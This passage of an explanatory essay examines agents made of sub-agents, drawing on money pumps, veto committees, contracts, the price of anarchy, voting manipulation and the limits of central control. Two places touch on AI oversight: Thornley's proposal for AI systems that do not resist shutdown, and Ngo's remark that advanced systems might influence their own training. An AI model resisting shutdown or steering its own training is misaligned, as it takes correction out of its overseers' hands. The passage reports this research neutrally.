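| C for B | +6 | +4 | −10 | 2–1 in favour |
| B for A | +4 | −10 | +6 | 2–1 in favour |
| A for C | −10 | +6 | +4 | 2–1 in favour |

Each sub-agent that votes in favour gains at least 4 points, so the fee never changes the result of a vote. After three swaps the robot holds the permit it started with, and every sub-agent is 3 points worse off. Over ten rounds, each would lose 30 points. This is a *money pump*, a series of trades that an agent accepts one at a time even though together they guarantee it a loss.

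The pump works only on an agent that judges each swap separately. A robot that kept a record of its fees could refuse the third swap. In the comments on Wentworth and Lorell's essay *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), one reader doubted that an agent with such preferences would want to change them, since every trade gives it what it prefers at the time. The reader instead expected capable agents to avoid pumps because whatever process shaped them had penalised the losses.

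Even if the argument succeeds, it rules out only circular preferences, and an agent can avoid those without ranking every pair of options.

### Action without an inner ruler

Several writers have described agents that act effectively with no part in charge. Minsky's *The Society of Mind* includes a "principle of non-compromise", according to which the longer a conflict lasts among an agent's subordinates, the weaker that agent becomes against its rivals. In his example, a child is playing with blocks. One sub-agent, Builder, works to make a tower taller, while another, Wrecker, works to knock it down. If their conflict continues, the agent above them, which manages playing with blocks, loses strength, and one that manages eating or sleeping takes over. The child then eats or sleeps, although no part has settled the conflict between Builder and Wrecker.

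That explains how a mind might escape deadlock without a judge, but it doesn't guarantee a good choice. A long conflict between the robot's speed and clearance sub-agents, for example, might let the battery sub-agent take over and send the robot to recharge with the parcel still on board.

The American psychiatrist George Ainslie, in *Picoeconomics* (1992), and *Breakdown of Will* (2001), applied a similar idea to conflicts over time. He argued that people and animals value a delayed reward at roughly

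V = A / (1 + kD),

where A is the size of the reward, D is the delay and k is a constant that measures impatience. Suppose that drinking on a given evening is worth 60 at once, a clear head is worth 100 a day later, and k is 1 per day. A week beforehand, drinking is worth 60/8 = 7.5 and staying sober 100/9 = 11.1, so the person plans to stay sober. On the evening itself, drinking is worth 60 and staying sober only 100/2 = 50, and the plan fails. Someone whose valuations fell by the same percentage each day would never switch like this.

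Ainslie described the person as a succession of interests, each in control for a while and none able to command the next, though they can still bargain. If the person expects to do on later evenings whatever they do tonight, tonight's choice covers the whole series. Over four evenings, drinking is worth 60 + 30 + 20 + 15 = 125 and staying sober is worth 50 + 33.3 + 25 + 20 = 128.3, so tonight's interest now favours staying sober too. With no inner executive to enforce it, the rule of staying sober holds only because a lapse tonight would make later lapses more likely. It breaks down if the person can treat tonight as an exception, such as a wedding.

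The philosopher Carol Rovane disagrees with Korsgaard about what counts as a single agent. In *The Bounds of Agency* (1998), she accepts that an agent must try to bring all its considerations together and act on the result, but she treats this unity as a project that people can take up for particular ends or decline. A group can take it up and deliberate as one agent. A single human being can also contain several agents, each unified around its own projects. Someone might, for example, run a business by one set of priorities and a family by another, and see nothing to gain from reconciling them. Korsgaard could reply that the business and the family still compete for one body, but a timetable would settle that conflict without giving them a shared purpose.

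### A committee with vetoes

Korsgaard, Ainslie and Rovane leave open whether an agent with several purposes must waste something. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, argued at first that it need not. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), he imagined a two-member committee that accepts a change only if neither member loses by it. One member wants pepperoni on a pizza and the other wants mushrooms. The committee will move from plain cheese to either topping, and from either topping to both, but it will never swap one topping for the other. Its preferences are *incomplete*, meaning that it doesn't rank either topping above the other but isn't indifferent between them. An indifferent agent would be willing to swap them back and forth.

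Nobody can drain money from a committee through a series of trades if each member can veto any change that harms it. If the robot's sub-agents had vetoes, the permit seller would earn nothing, because each of the three swaps leaves one sub-agent 10 points worse off, and that sub-agent would block it.

Wentworth also argued the reverse, that a unanimous committee can represent any preferences without cycles, at least when the number of options is finite. Each member scores the options, and the committee prefers one option to another only if every member scores it higher. We cannot tell from this representation which parts the system actually has. A robot that refuses every swap among three routes might have three sub-agents with vetoes, but it would behave the same way with two, one ranking the routes A, B, C and the other C, B, A.

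A reader of the essay pointed out that the committee's preferences seemed to depend entirely on the requirement of unanimity. The same two members would produce different preferences under another rule, such as one that let a frustrated member sabotage the pizza. Wentworth mostly agreed, but added that some systems behave like unanimous committees without looking like them. In a market, every trader can refuse a bad deal, so the market as a whole never chooses between two distributions of wealth. He also conceded that incomplete preferences don't determine what a system does when it has neither option yet and must pick one. The robot at the depot is in that position, so it needs something besides vetoes to start moving.

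### A contract between sub-agents

Four years later, after an objection from another researcher, Wentworth changed his mind. He and David Lorell argued in *Why Not Subagents?* that a committee with vetoes can miss gains that all its members want, and can recover them by contract. Their example is again a pizza, but the reasoning also applies to the robot. Leave the battery sub-agent out and give each of the other two a veto. Then suppose there are sometimes roadworks on the hill, which make route A slower and more crowded:

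| Sub-agent | A with roadworks | A | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| Clearance | 4 | 6 | 10 |

Both sub-agents prefer route A when it is clear to the same route with roadworks. One ranks the canal, route C, above both versions of A, and the other ranks it below both. No utility function fits their combined preferences. If "no agreed preference" meant "equally good", C would be exactly as good as A with or without roadworks. The two versions of A would then be equally good, but both sub-agents prefer the clear one.

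On half of all days, a dispatcher assigns the robot the roadworks and offers the canal instead. On the other half, the dispatcher assigns the canal and offers a clear route A. The speed sub-agent vetoes the first swap and the clearance sub-agent vetoes the second, so the robot spends half its days in the roadworks and half on the canal, averaging 4 for speed and 7 for clearance. If both sub-agents give up their vetoes, the robot still spends half its days on the canal but spends the other half on a clear route A instead of in the roadworks, and the averages rise to 5 and 8.

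The same contract can fail when the two offers are not equally common. If the robot starts in the roadworks on a quarter of days and on the canal on the rest, the vetoes give average scores of 2 for speed and 8.5 for clearance. Without the vetoes, clearance falls to 7, so the clearance sub-agent would not sign. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising. The speed sub-agent gives up its veto for certain, and the clearance sub-agent has a one-in-three chance, settled by a single draw, of permanently losing its own. On average, the robot then uses the canal on three quarters of days, as before, and a clear route A on the rest. The expected scores are 2.5 for speed and 9 for clearance, so both sub-agents gain half a point.

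Wentworth and Lorell argue that this works whenever all members prefer one option to another and can't agree how a third compares with either. Raising one probability makes the third option more common and raising the other makes it less common, so some pair of probabilities leaves its frequency unchanged. With that pair, the only effect is to replace a worse option with a better one. Preferences without this pattern already fit a utility function. A committee that keeps signing contracts until it has nothing left to gain will therefore end up acting as if it had one purpose.

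Wentworth and Lorell admit that their argument is not rigorous, and it depends on two assumptions. The first is that the sub-agents agree on how often each offer will come. If the speed sub-agent expects the two kinds of day to be equally common and the clearance sub-agent does not, there may be no probabilities that both will accept, although bets or insurance between them might help. The second is that the sub-agents look ahead when they sign the contract but consider only the current swap when they decide whether to veto it. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that this makes sense if a designer, or evolution, sets the preferences in advance.

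The contract must also hold after the draw. In two cases out of three, the clearance sub-agent keeps its veto and the robot travels by the canal every day. The speed sub-agent then scores 0, when it would have scored 2 without a contract, so it would want to withdraw. Hart and Halonen-Akatwijuka (2024) argue in *More is Less* that people sometimes leave contracts incomplete on purpose, because covering one more event gives the parties less to argue about if it happens but can make negotiation harder if it doesn't. Whether that applies to sub-agents depends on whether they can hold one another to earlier terms as people do.

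### Planning without a complete ranking

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who works on AI safety, raised a more basic objection in the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*. He argued that the committee misses gains because it judges each swap separately, not because its preferences are incomplete. His "Caprice Rule" compares whole sequences of trades. An agent must not choose a sequence if another available one is at least as good by every sub-agent's scores and better by at least one. It may choose any other sequence. Suppose the robot is in the roadworks and knows that it can swap to the canal and from there to a clear route A. The vetoes would block the first swap. Under Thornley's rule, the robot makes both swaps because a clear route A is better for both sub-agents than staying in the roadworks, and it never has to decide whether A is better than the canal.

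Wentworth replied that a real agent rarely knows which trades it will be able to make later. Thornley answered that the agent can take into account the probability of each trade being offered. If the second offer comes only half the time, swapping to the canal gives expected scores of 5 for speed and 8 for clearance, and staying in the roadworks gives 8 and 4. Neither choice is better for both sub-agents, so the rule permits either. Another commenter constructed a money pump against the rule, then withdrew it after realising that the agent would never make the choice the pump relied on. That commenter concluded that the rule amounts to picking the best overall policy in advance and sticking to it.

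In the robot example, an agent that compared whole policies would get the gain from the contract on its own. Refusing every swap averages 4 and 7 on the two scores, while accepting every swap averages 5 and 8, so the rule forbids refusing them all. If the robot can also randomise, any plan that no other plan or mixture of plans beats is best under some weighting of the scores. An observer watching it carry out one plan could therefore describe it as having a single purpose. But the robot could use different weights to choose its next plan, which an agent with one fixed utility function would not do.

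Thornley partly agrees with Wentworth and Lorell. He accepts that a far-sighted designer could improve a short-sighted agent by completing its preferences, provided that some opportunities are more likely than others. If the opportunities are equally likely, completing the preferences may not help. For example, an agent might pick option A with probability *p* and option B otherwise, with a 0.5 chance of missing an improved version of whichever option it picks. Its overall chance of missing a gain is 0.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) = 0.5, so committing it to either option doesn't change that chance.

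Thornley also acknowledges a serious limitation of his proposal to use incomplete preferences to build AI systems that don't resist being shut down. An agent that follows his rule has no reason to object if something fills the gaps in its preferences, so the gaps may not last.

### Coalitions that keep their members

Richard Ngo, one of the authors of the work on pooled distributions, has proposed a design in which sub-agents bargain and follow shared procedures but keep their own goals. *Coalitional agency* (2024) rests on three premises:

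- An agent's goals behave like sub-agents that understand their situation and protect their own interests.
- The agent also has a goal of making its goals more systematic, and this goal bargains with the others over how they develop.
- Outside incentives don't control the agent's behaviour, but they affect each goal's bargaining position and how easily the goals can make binding agreements.

An agent like this might never end up with one simple goal. A goal that gained influence early could keep it, even after other sub-agents became far more capable. Ngo gives the example of his childhood goals, which still influence him. He treats an agent with a single goal as the extreme case, in which the desire to make goals systematic has overwhelming bargaining power. He also cites work by Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who studies agency, on why a fair bargain may violate the standard rules of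 expected utility, as the max-min rule does.

Ngo calls the idea speculative and vague, and he raises doubts about each premise. A sub-agent that represents a broad worldview might understand its situation, but this is less plausible for smaller parts. Training may change an AI system's goals without any chance for bargaining, though Ngo thinks advanced systems could find ways to influence their own training. Binding agreements are the hardest problem, because a later and better-informed version of the agent may see an old commitment as a serious mistake. He suggests that an agent that breaks its past self's promises gives its future self a reason to do the same. Ainslie's drinker relies on a similar link between present and future choices, which is weakest when an exception looks justified.

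Consulting every member also has drawbacks. If ten sub-agents each have a veto and each independently approves 90% of proposals, only about 35% will pass. Ngo also worries about what the economist Robin Hanson calls organisational rot, in which departments lose their separate roles and the organisation works less and less well. A coalition risks this by letting many sub-agents weigh in on each decision. As possible remedies, Ngo suggests drawing clear boundaries between the sub-agents' responsibilities or reorganising the sub-agents from time to time, but he notes that members may not trust a reorganisation imposed from above. One commenter thought the real damage came from sub-agents competing to get round the boundaries, and suggested that giving them a say might lead to better compromises.

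Another commenter complained that Ngo gives no reason to use coalitions except that they avoid some problems of other designs. For many tasks, a simpler arrangement in which an agent manages its sub-agents avoids the need to bargain. Suppose an agent wants caffeine and starts a sub-agent to fetch coffee, but the coffee machine is broken and the agent decides on tea. The coffee sub-agent should then stop. A *managed* sub-agent does, because the part that created it can redirect it or shut it down, while an *unmanaged* one keeps pursuing coffee and may get in the way of the tea. But tight restrictions can also stop a sub-agent from finding a solution that its manager didn't foresee. And a manager can only direct sub-agents that it created or controls, so bargaining remains an option for parts that already have power of their own.

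## What is lost when the parts act without a controller?

Bargaining works only if the parts can negotiate and keep agreements, and in many systems they do neither. Each driver in a city, for example, picks the quickest road without negotiating with the others. Economists and computer scientists have calculated how much worse such a system performs than one in which a controller assigns the roads.

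The comparison requires a measure of how well the whole system does. The delivery robot has no such measure until somebody decides how to weigh speed against battery and clearance. Traffic is easier to measure because every driver wants a short journey, so an observer can add up the hours and treat the total as the system's cost. An outcome is stable, or a *Nash equilibrium*, if no part can lower its own cost by changing only its own choice. The *price of anarchy* is the system's cost in the worst stable outcome divided by the lowest cost achievable. A value of 1 means the system loses nothing by having no controller.

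*The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games as a Function of the Demand* (2019) traces the idea that selfish choices waste resources back at least to the economist Arthur Pigou in 1920. The computer scientists Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou proposed a ratio to measure this waste in 1999, and Papadimitriou named it the price of anarchy in 2001.

### Pigou's two roads

Suppose many drivers want to get from one town to another. A wide road always takes one hour. A narrow road takes x hours, where x is the fraction of drivers using it, so it takes half an hour if half of them use it and an hour if they all do. As long as anyone is on the wide road, the narrow one is quicker. The only stable outcome is therefore for everyone to take the narrow road, and every journey then takes an hour.

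If a controller sent a fraction x of the drivers along the narrow road, the average journey would take

x × x + (1 − x) × 1 = 1 − x + x² hours.

The average travel time is lowest at x = 1/2, where it is 3/4 of an hour, so the price of anarchy is 1 ÷ 3/4 = 4/3. The even split leaves nobody worse off, since half the drivers still take an hour and the other half now take 30 minutes. But it isn't stable, because any driver on the wide road could save half an hour by switching. Drivers who switch slow down everyone else on the narrow road, and they ignore that delay because it falls on other people. Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses (2004), in *Selfish Routing in Capacitated Networks*, trace this explanation to Jules Dupuit in 1849.

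### The worst case

Roughgarden and Tardos proved in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* (2001) that the price of anarchy is at most 4/3 on a road network of any size if every road's travel time is linear, meaning that it is a fixed time b plus an amount ax that grows in proportion to the traffic x. Pigou's two-road network reaches this limit.

The proof starts by halving the selfish traffic on every road. If a road carries x drivers and takes ax + b to travel, one more driver raises the total travel time on it by 2ax + b. The newcomer spends ax + b, and the others together lose ax. At half the traffic, the added time is ax + b, which is the travel time that selfish drivers face at full traffic. Selfish drivers even out the travel times of the routes they use, so halving their traffic evens out the added times, and that is the condition for the best possible routing. The halved traffic therefore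 carries half the drivers in the least total time, which is at least a quarter of the total under selfish routing. Adding the other half of the drivers adds at least another half of the selfish total. No routing of all the drivers can therefore take less than 3/4 of the selfish total.

The limit of 4/3 no longer holds if congestion sets in more sharply. Suppose the narrow road takes x¹⁰ hours. It still never takes more than an hour, so selfish drivers all use it and spend an hour each. The best split sends about 79% of them along it and cuts the average journey to about 0.28 hours. The price of anarchy is therefore about 3.5, and it grows without limit as the power of x increases. Roughgarden and Tardos found that, even in these cases, selfish drivers never spend more time in total than the best routing would need for twice as many drivers.

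Actual losses may be smaller. *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) reports an estimated upper bound of 1.11 to 1.22 on the price of anarchy in Singapore. *Data-Driven Models of Selfish Routing* (2020) notes the criticism that networks like Pigou's are unnatural because they allow arbitrarily large differences in speed between routes. The loss also depends on the amount of traffic, as *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms* (2012) shows for Pigou's roads. If at most half the usual number of drivers set out, there is no loss, because the narrow road is the right choice for all of them. With twice the usual number, the price of anarchy is 8/7, or about 1.14.

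### When another option hurts everyone

In 1968 the German mathematician Dietrich Braess described a road network in which adding a road makes every journey longer. In Roughgarden and Tardos's version, drivers choose between a northern and a southern route. The northern route follows a narrow road to a village and then a wide road to the destination. The southern route follows a wide road to another village and then a narrow road to the destination. A narrow road takes x hours, where x is the fraction of drivers using it, and a wide road always takes one hour. Half the drivers take each route, so every journey takes 1/2 + 1 = 3/2 hours, which is the best a controller could achieve.

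Then somebody builds a bridge from the northern village to the southern one, and crossing it takes no time. A driver can now use both narrow roads, and neither is ever slower than a wide road, which takes an hour. Everyone ends up using both narrow roads, which now take an hour each, so every journey takes two hours. Going back to an old route would also take two hours. The best routing still averages 3/2 hours without using the bridge, so the price of anarchy is again 4/3.

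A controller could close the bridge, but detecting the paradox in a large network is computationally difficult. The paradox can also occur in systems whose parts make no choices. Cohen and Horowitz constructed a mechanical version in which strings and springs hold up a weight, and cutting a taut string makes the weight rise. Roughgarden and Tardos's theorem limits this effect too, so the weight hangs at least three quarters as far below its support as before, no matter how many strings and springs someone cuts.

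### A toll instead of a commander

A controller can remove the loss on Pigou's roads without telling anyone where to drive. It can charge a toll on the narrow road that drivers consider as bad as half an hour's delay. Drivers then compare x + 1/2 with 1, so they move to the narrow road when fewer than half of them are on it and leave it when more than half are. Traffic settles at the best split, with half on each road. Like the price-setter for the gas wells, the toll-setter is a coordinator only in a limited sense.

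The toll equals the delay that one more driver imposes on the others at the best split. For a road whose travel time is ℓ(x) when it carries traffic x, that delay is x × ℓ′(x), where ℓ′(x) is the rate at which travel time rises with traffic. If every road has this toll, selfish drivers produce the best routing on any network, provided that each added driver increases the total time spent on a road by at least as much as the previous driver did. In Braess's network the toll on each narrow road is again 1/2, and the even split is then stable, with the bridge empty.

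The toll doesn't by itself make the drivers better off. Those on the narrow road spend half an hour and pay the equivalent of another half hour, so every driver still gives up the equivalent of one hour. The whole gain goes into toll revenue, and the drivers benefit only if the toll-setter spends that revenue on them or gives it back.

### Do selfish parts settle down?

The price of anarchy describes stable outcomes, so it matters whether the parts reach one. Suppose Pigou's roads have four drivers, and a trip on the narrow road takes 15 minutes multiplied by the number of drivers on it. All four start on the wide road and switch one at a time whenever switching saves them time.

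| Drivers on the narrow road | Hours saved by the latest driver to switch | Potential | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 3.25 | 3.25 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2.75 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 3.25 |

The fourth driver would save nothing by switching, so the switching stops there. The *potential* is a number for the whole system that falls by exactly the amount the switching driver saves. Here, it is the sum of the travel times each driver would face on joining their road, if the drivers joined one after another. A *potential game* is one in which such a number exists for every combination of choices. Any move that helps the part making it lowers the potential. If the number of combinations is finite, the potential can't keep falling, so parts that improve one at a time must reach a stable outcome.

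That outcome need not be the best one. The third driver saves a quarter of an hour but delays each of the other two on the narrow road by the same amount, so the potential falls while total travel time rises. A potential game can also have several stable outcomes. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives an example in which two players may stop at an outcome that earns them 4 each or at one that earns them 5 and 4, depending on where they start. A coordinator could help here just by suggesting a starting point.

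In other games the parts never settle. Suppose a patrol robot's goal is to be on the same street as a courier robot, and the courier's goal is to be on a different street. If both are on High Street, the courier moves to Mill Lane and the patrol robot follows. The courier then moves back to High Street and the patrol robot follows again, so both are back where they started. Each of the four moves helped the robot that made it, so the game cannot have a potential, which would have to fall four times and still end at its starting value. In the only equilibrium, each robot chooses its street by tossing a coin.

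### Parts that are still learning

Even when an equilibrium exists, it can be very hard to compute. A commentary in Communications of the ACM cites computer scientist Kamal Jain's remark that if a laptop can't find the equilibrium, the market can't either.

Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, showed that many of the known bounds hold even if the parts never find an equilibrium. Take any outcome s and the best outcome s\*. For each part, work out what it would pay if it alone switched to its choice in s\* while the others stayed as they are in s, and add up these costs. The game is *smooth* if there are fixed numbers λ and μ, with μ below 1, such that the sum never exceeds

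λ × C(s\*) + μ × C(s),

where C is the total cost of an outcome. If s is an equilibrium, no part gains by switching, so C(s) can't exceed that sum either. It follows that C(s) is at most λ/(1 − μ) times C(s\*).

For roads with linear travel times and a finite number of drivers, λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3 satisfy the condition, so the price of anarchy is at most 5/2. This bound is higher than 4/3 because each driver now makes up a noticeable share of the traffic.

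The smoothness condition covers every outcome, so the argument also works for averages over time. Suppose drivers choose routes every day and learn from experience. A driver has *no regret* if, in the long run, no single route taken every day would have given a lower average travel time. Several simple learning algorithms guarantee this. If every driver has no regret, their long-run average travel time is at most 5/2 times the lowest possible, even if they never settle on fixed routes.

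One of Roughgarden's examples has four drivers and six roads, and each road takes as many hours to travel as it has drivers. If the drivers all take different roads, every journey takes an hour, and this arrangement is stable. But they might instead use only roads 1, 3 and 5 on some days and only roads 2, 4 and 6 on others, with two drivers sharing a road and the other two each driving alone. If they rotate evenly through all such arrangements, each driver averages an hour and a half, and none would have done better by always taking the same road.

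The guarantee also weakens only gradually if the parts settle for slightly less than their best option. If drivers tolerate journeys up to 10% longer than their best alternative, the bound rises from 2.5 to about 2.9. But some bounds don't extend to learners. When a finite number of drivers choose between parallel roads with linear travel times, the price of anarchy is 4/3 if each driver commits to one road. It can be higher if they choose at random, so no smoothness argument could prove the 4/3 bound.

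### What a toll-setter must know

A controller that sets tolls needs less information than one that commands drivers directly, but it still needs some. The half-hour toll on Pigou's narrow road is right only while the wide road takes an hour. If roadworks lengthen the wide road's travel time to an hour and a half, three quarters of the drivers should use the narrow road, but with the old toll all of them will. A toll that always equals x hours, where x is the share of drivers on the narrow road, adjusts by itself. Drivers then compare 2x hours on the narrow road, including the toll, with 1.5 hours on the wide one, and x settles at 3/4. To set that toll, the controller has to know the traffic on the narrow road and how quickly congestion slows it, but nothing about the wide road or where individual drivers are going.

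It also has to know how much drivers value their time. If drivers consider the charge equal to 0.2 hours instead of 0.5, 80% of them use the narrow road and the average journey takes 0.84 hours. If they consider it equal to 0.8 hours, only 20% use the narrow road, and the average is the same.

Controllers that can't charge money may be able to impose delays instead. *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms* considers delays that a controller must set before it knows how much traffic will come. On Pigou's roads, well-chosen delays remove the loss at every level of traffic. For any two parallel roads with linear travel times, the best choice of delays reduces the worst case from 4/3 to about 1.19 times the best possible total travel time, with the added delays included.

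### When the parts report their own preferences

Toll-setters can count cars, but a coordinator that combines purposes may have to rely on the parts to report their preferences, and a part may gain by misreporting. Suppose the delivery robot's sub-agents vote between routes A and B, then between the winner and route C. If they all vote honestly, C wins, which is the speed sub-agent's last choice. If the speed sub-agent votes for B in the first round, although it prefers A, B wins that round and then beats C, so the sub-agent gets its second choice.

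Other voting rules have the same weakness. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Mark Satterthwaite, in 1975, proved that if at least three outcomes can win and chance plays no part, a voting rule either makes one party a dictator or sometimes rewards a party for misreporting its preferences. Gibbard's proof covers any procedure in which each party chooses a move, so asking for scores instead of rankings doesn't help.

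The theorem assumes that the parties could have any preferences, and in some narrower cases they can't gain by misreporting theirs. In the earlier example of choosing a driving speed, the coordinator can pick the middle value of the sub-agents' ideal speeds. A sub-agent that wants to go faster can't raise the result by exaggerating, because the middle value doesn't change.

Choosing partly by chance can also remove the incentive to lie. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, proved that such a rule does this only if it is a lottery over simpler rules, each of which either lets one party decide or allows only two outcomes. The robot could draw one sub-agent at random and take its favourite route, and no sub-agent would gain by lying. But if a new route opened that all three scored 9 out of 10, the robot would never take it, because it would be nobody's favourite.

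Payments avoid that waste if the parts have a common currency that they care about. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism charges each party for the loss its presence causes the others, much as a congestion toll does. In an example adapted from Garrido-Merchán, three robots bid for two charging slots. One values the morning slot at 6, another values the evening slot at 5, and a third needs both and values the pair at 9. The first two robots get the slots, for a total value of 11. Without the morning robot, the other two could have had a total value of 9 instead of 5, so the morning robot pays 9 − 5 = 4. By the same reasoning, the evening robot pays 9 − 6 = 3.

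A robot's own claim affects whether it wins but not the price it pays, so no robot can gain by misreporting alone, though two can gain by misreporting together. If the morning and evening robots each claim a value of 9, each appears to cause the others no loss, so both get their slots for free.

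## What limits how much one controller can direct?

A coordinator may direct a system badly even if every part reports its preferences honestly, because it may have too few responses for the situations it faces or too little time to process the reports. A real coordinator may therefore fall short of the best possible outcome, which is the benchmark for the price of anarchy.

### Enough responses for the disturbances

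*An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), by the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, treats control as a game played on a table of outcomes. A disturbance determines the row. The regulator sees the row and picks a column, and the outcome is the entry where they cross. The regulator tries to get the same good outcome every time. Ashby assumed that no outcome appears twice in a column, so a regulator that never changes its response gets a different outcome for every disturbance.

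With 16 disturbances and 4 responses, the regulator can at best get the same outcome in four rows, by using a different column in each. In the fifth row it has to reuse a column, which gives a new outcome. Each outcome therefore covers at most four disturbances, and at least 16/4 = 4 outcomes remain. Ashby called the general rule the *law of requisite variety* and wrote it with logarithms:

V_O ≥ V_D − V_R,

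where V_D, V_R and V_O measure the variety of the disturbances, the responses and the outcomes. In bits (one bit is a single yes-or-no choice), the example gives 4 − 2 = 2 bits, or four outcomes. Holding the outcome constant would take 16 responses.

This is a theorem about tables, so an experiment can't refute it and can only check whether a real system fits its assumption. A tortoise's shell doesn't fit, since it turns many different blows into the same harmless outcome without any response. If each outcome appears k times in a column, the minimum falls to 16/(4k), so with k = 4 the same regulator might hold the outcome constant. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* describes a bacterium that copes with a complex environment using only two actions, increasing or decreasing its random movement. *An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems*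 (2014) adds that systems can deflect small impacts without a specific response but have to respond to large ones. A long list of disturbances is therefore poor evidence that a controller is overloaded, unless each disturbance needs its own response.

Ashby also showed that a regulator can't do better than its communication channels allow. In one of his exercises, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. The general has ten signallers, who each send him 60 letters a minute for eight hours, at 2 bits a letter. He therefore receives 576,000 bits a day, while the enemy's variety is ten million. Even with better intelligence, he could dictate only 500 bits a minute for 12 hours, or 360,000 bits a day. Ashby applied the same reasoning to Hitler's supposedly total control of Germany, which he put at "just 1 man-power".

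The law also applies to a regulator made of many parts. Ten commanders who each watch one enemy division can together take in more than the general can, but they have to coordinate if the enemy divisions do.

### Coordination that passes through the top

The physicist Yaneer Bar-Yam used a *complexity profile* to describe this tension. It gives the amount of information needed to describe a system's behaviour at each scale, where a larger scale means that more parts act together. Take four robots that each turn left or right with equal probability:

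| Arrangement | Scale 1 | Scale 2 | Scale 3 | Scale 4 | Sum (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each robot turns independently | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Two pairs, each turning together | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| All four turn together | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The sum never changes, so the robots can act together on a larger scale only by giving up some of their independent behaviour. *A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity and the Multi-scale Law of Requisite Variety* (Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam, 2022) constructs complexity profiles for which Ashby's law holds at every scale. An earlier definition did not guarantee this, although several analyses had relied on it. Under the new law, a country that sets education policy entirely at national level will fail towns that have different needs, and cities that each set their own trade policy will also fail. A system with enough complexity at every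 scale can still respond wrongly, so the law can prove that a system will fail but not that it will succeed.

Bar-Yam's *Complexity Rising* (2002) applied the idea to hierarchies. In his idealised hierarchy, two workers can coordinate only through a boss they share. All coordination between parts of the organisation must therefore pass through some controller, and the behaviour of the whole can't be more complex than the person at the top can handle. A Roman legion fits within that limit because thousands of soldiers do the same simple thing, but Bar-Yam thinks supplying food to a large city exceeds it because thousands of shops and restaurants need different deliveries.

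Principia Cybernetica's *Control hierarchy* draws almost the opposite conclusion, arguing that a higher level of control must appear when there is too much variety for one regulator. But the extra level works only if most of the coordination happens inside the groups below it. Suppose a director who can handle 100 matters a day oversees twenty departments, which form 190 pairs. If each pair has two matters to settle every day, the director faces 380. Four middle managers with five departments each would take over 80 of these, leaving 300 for the director. If each pair of departments under different managers instead had only one matter to settle every ten days, the director would get 15 a day.

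Bar-Yam's limit also depends on how much the top delegates. *An Introduction to Complex Systems Science and its Applications* (2019), which he later co-wrote, restricts the limit to behaviour that involves the whole organisation. Lower levels can make other decisions themselves, and no type of hierarchy is best for every environment. Links between neighbours also avoid the limit, as when cities copy one another's successful policies without going through the national government.

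A computer acting as the controller might handle far more than a person could. Bar-Yam replied that the difficulty of getting data in and out would often prevent this, but he gave no measurements. Matching the right response to each condition is also harder than having enough responses. With ten conditions and ten responses, there are 3,628,800 ways to assign a different response to each condition.

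His historical evidence, which includes the fall of command economies and the spread of decision teams in companies, fits the argument, but those changes had other causes too. The *Introduction* acknowledges that its own examples rest on rough comparisons, not calculated profiles. A direct test would count the matters that need a decision for the whole organisation and check whether performance drops once there are more of them than its top level can process.

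### Knowledge that stays with the parts

A controller with plenty of capacity may still lack the relevant facts. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that an economy depends on knowledge that no single mind has in full. Much of it concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as an idle machine, a worker whose skills could be better used, or a half-empty cargo ship about to sail.

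Hayek gave two reasons why a central planner can't simply collect this knowledge. First, statistics lump together things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may determine what someone should do. A report of 100 idle lorries doesn't show which of them are refrigerated and near the fish market. Second, circumstances change every day, and a plan that waits for a central board to gather everything will come too late. Hayek concluded that the people on the spot should make the final decisions.

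People making local decisions also need to know something about the rest of the economy, and according to Hayek they can learn enough from prices. If a tin mine closes or somebody finds a new use for tin, the price rises. Manufacturers then use less tin, even if they don't know why the price rose, and suppliers of substitutes adjust too.

Supporters of planning have long replied that better machines would solve the problem. According to Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning*, the Polish economist Oskar Lange called the market "a computing device of the pre-electronic age", and in 1962 Victor Glushkov proposed a nationwide computer network to the Soviet authorities. More recently, Acemoglu (2023) suggested that AI may have changed the terms of Hayek's argument, and Gmeiner wrote that gathering dispersed knowledge is still difficult but far easier than before.

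This reply is a strong answer to Hayek's point about statistics, because a central computer can store a record for every lorry, including its location and whether it is refrigerated, instead of relying on totals. It also weakens the point about delay wherever sensors report within seconds. An experiment could test both by giving a central planner live data and checking whether its decisions match those of people on the spot.

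Other parts of the argument don't depend on computing power. *An Agent Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning* (Martinelli, 2024) stresses that economic knowledge can be tacit, like a person's practical sense of their own abilities. A worker who can't put this knowledge into words can't type it into a database, although a computer might infer some of it from what the worker does. *On the feasibility of technosocialism* (Boettke and Candela, 2023) argues that computation can't replace the discoveries that competition produces. For example, nobody knows how many people will buy a new drink until somebody tries to sell it.

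Truth on the Market's *How Much Information Do Markets Require?* (2023) makes the more limited claim that markets need less information from each participant than the alternatives do, whatever computers are available. It says economists made this claim precise in the 1970s and 1980s. If it is right, coordinating through prices would take less information even if a planner could also do the job.

These limits affect some machines more than others. A designer can usually read the memory of every module in a delivery robot, so tacit knowledge is less of an obstacle there than in an economy. Delay still matters, because a crowd may have moved by the time a distant dispatcher hears about it.

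### Strong links inside groups, weak links between them

Prices work because a manufacturer needs only a summary of what is happening elsewhere. Simon described a general condition under which summaries are enough, and introduced it with a parable about how complex systems arise.

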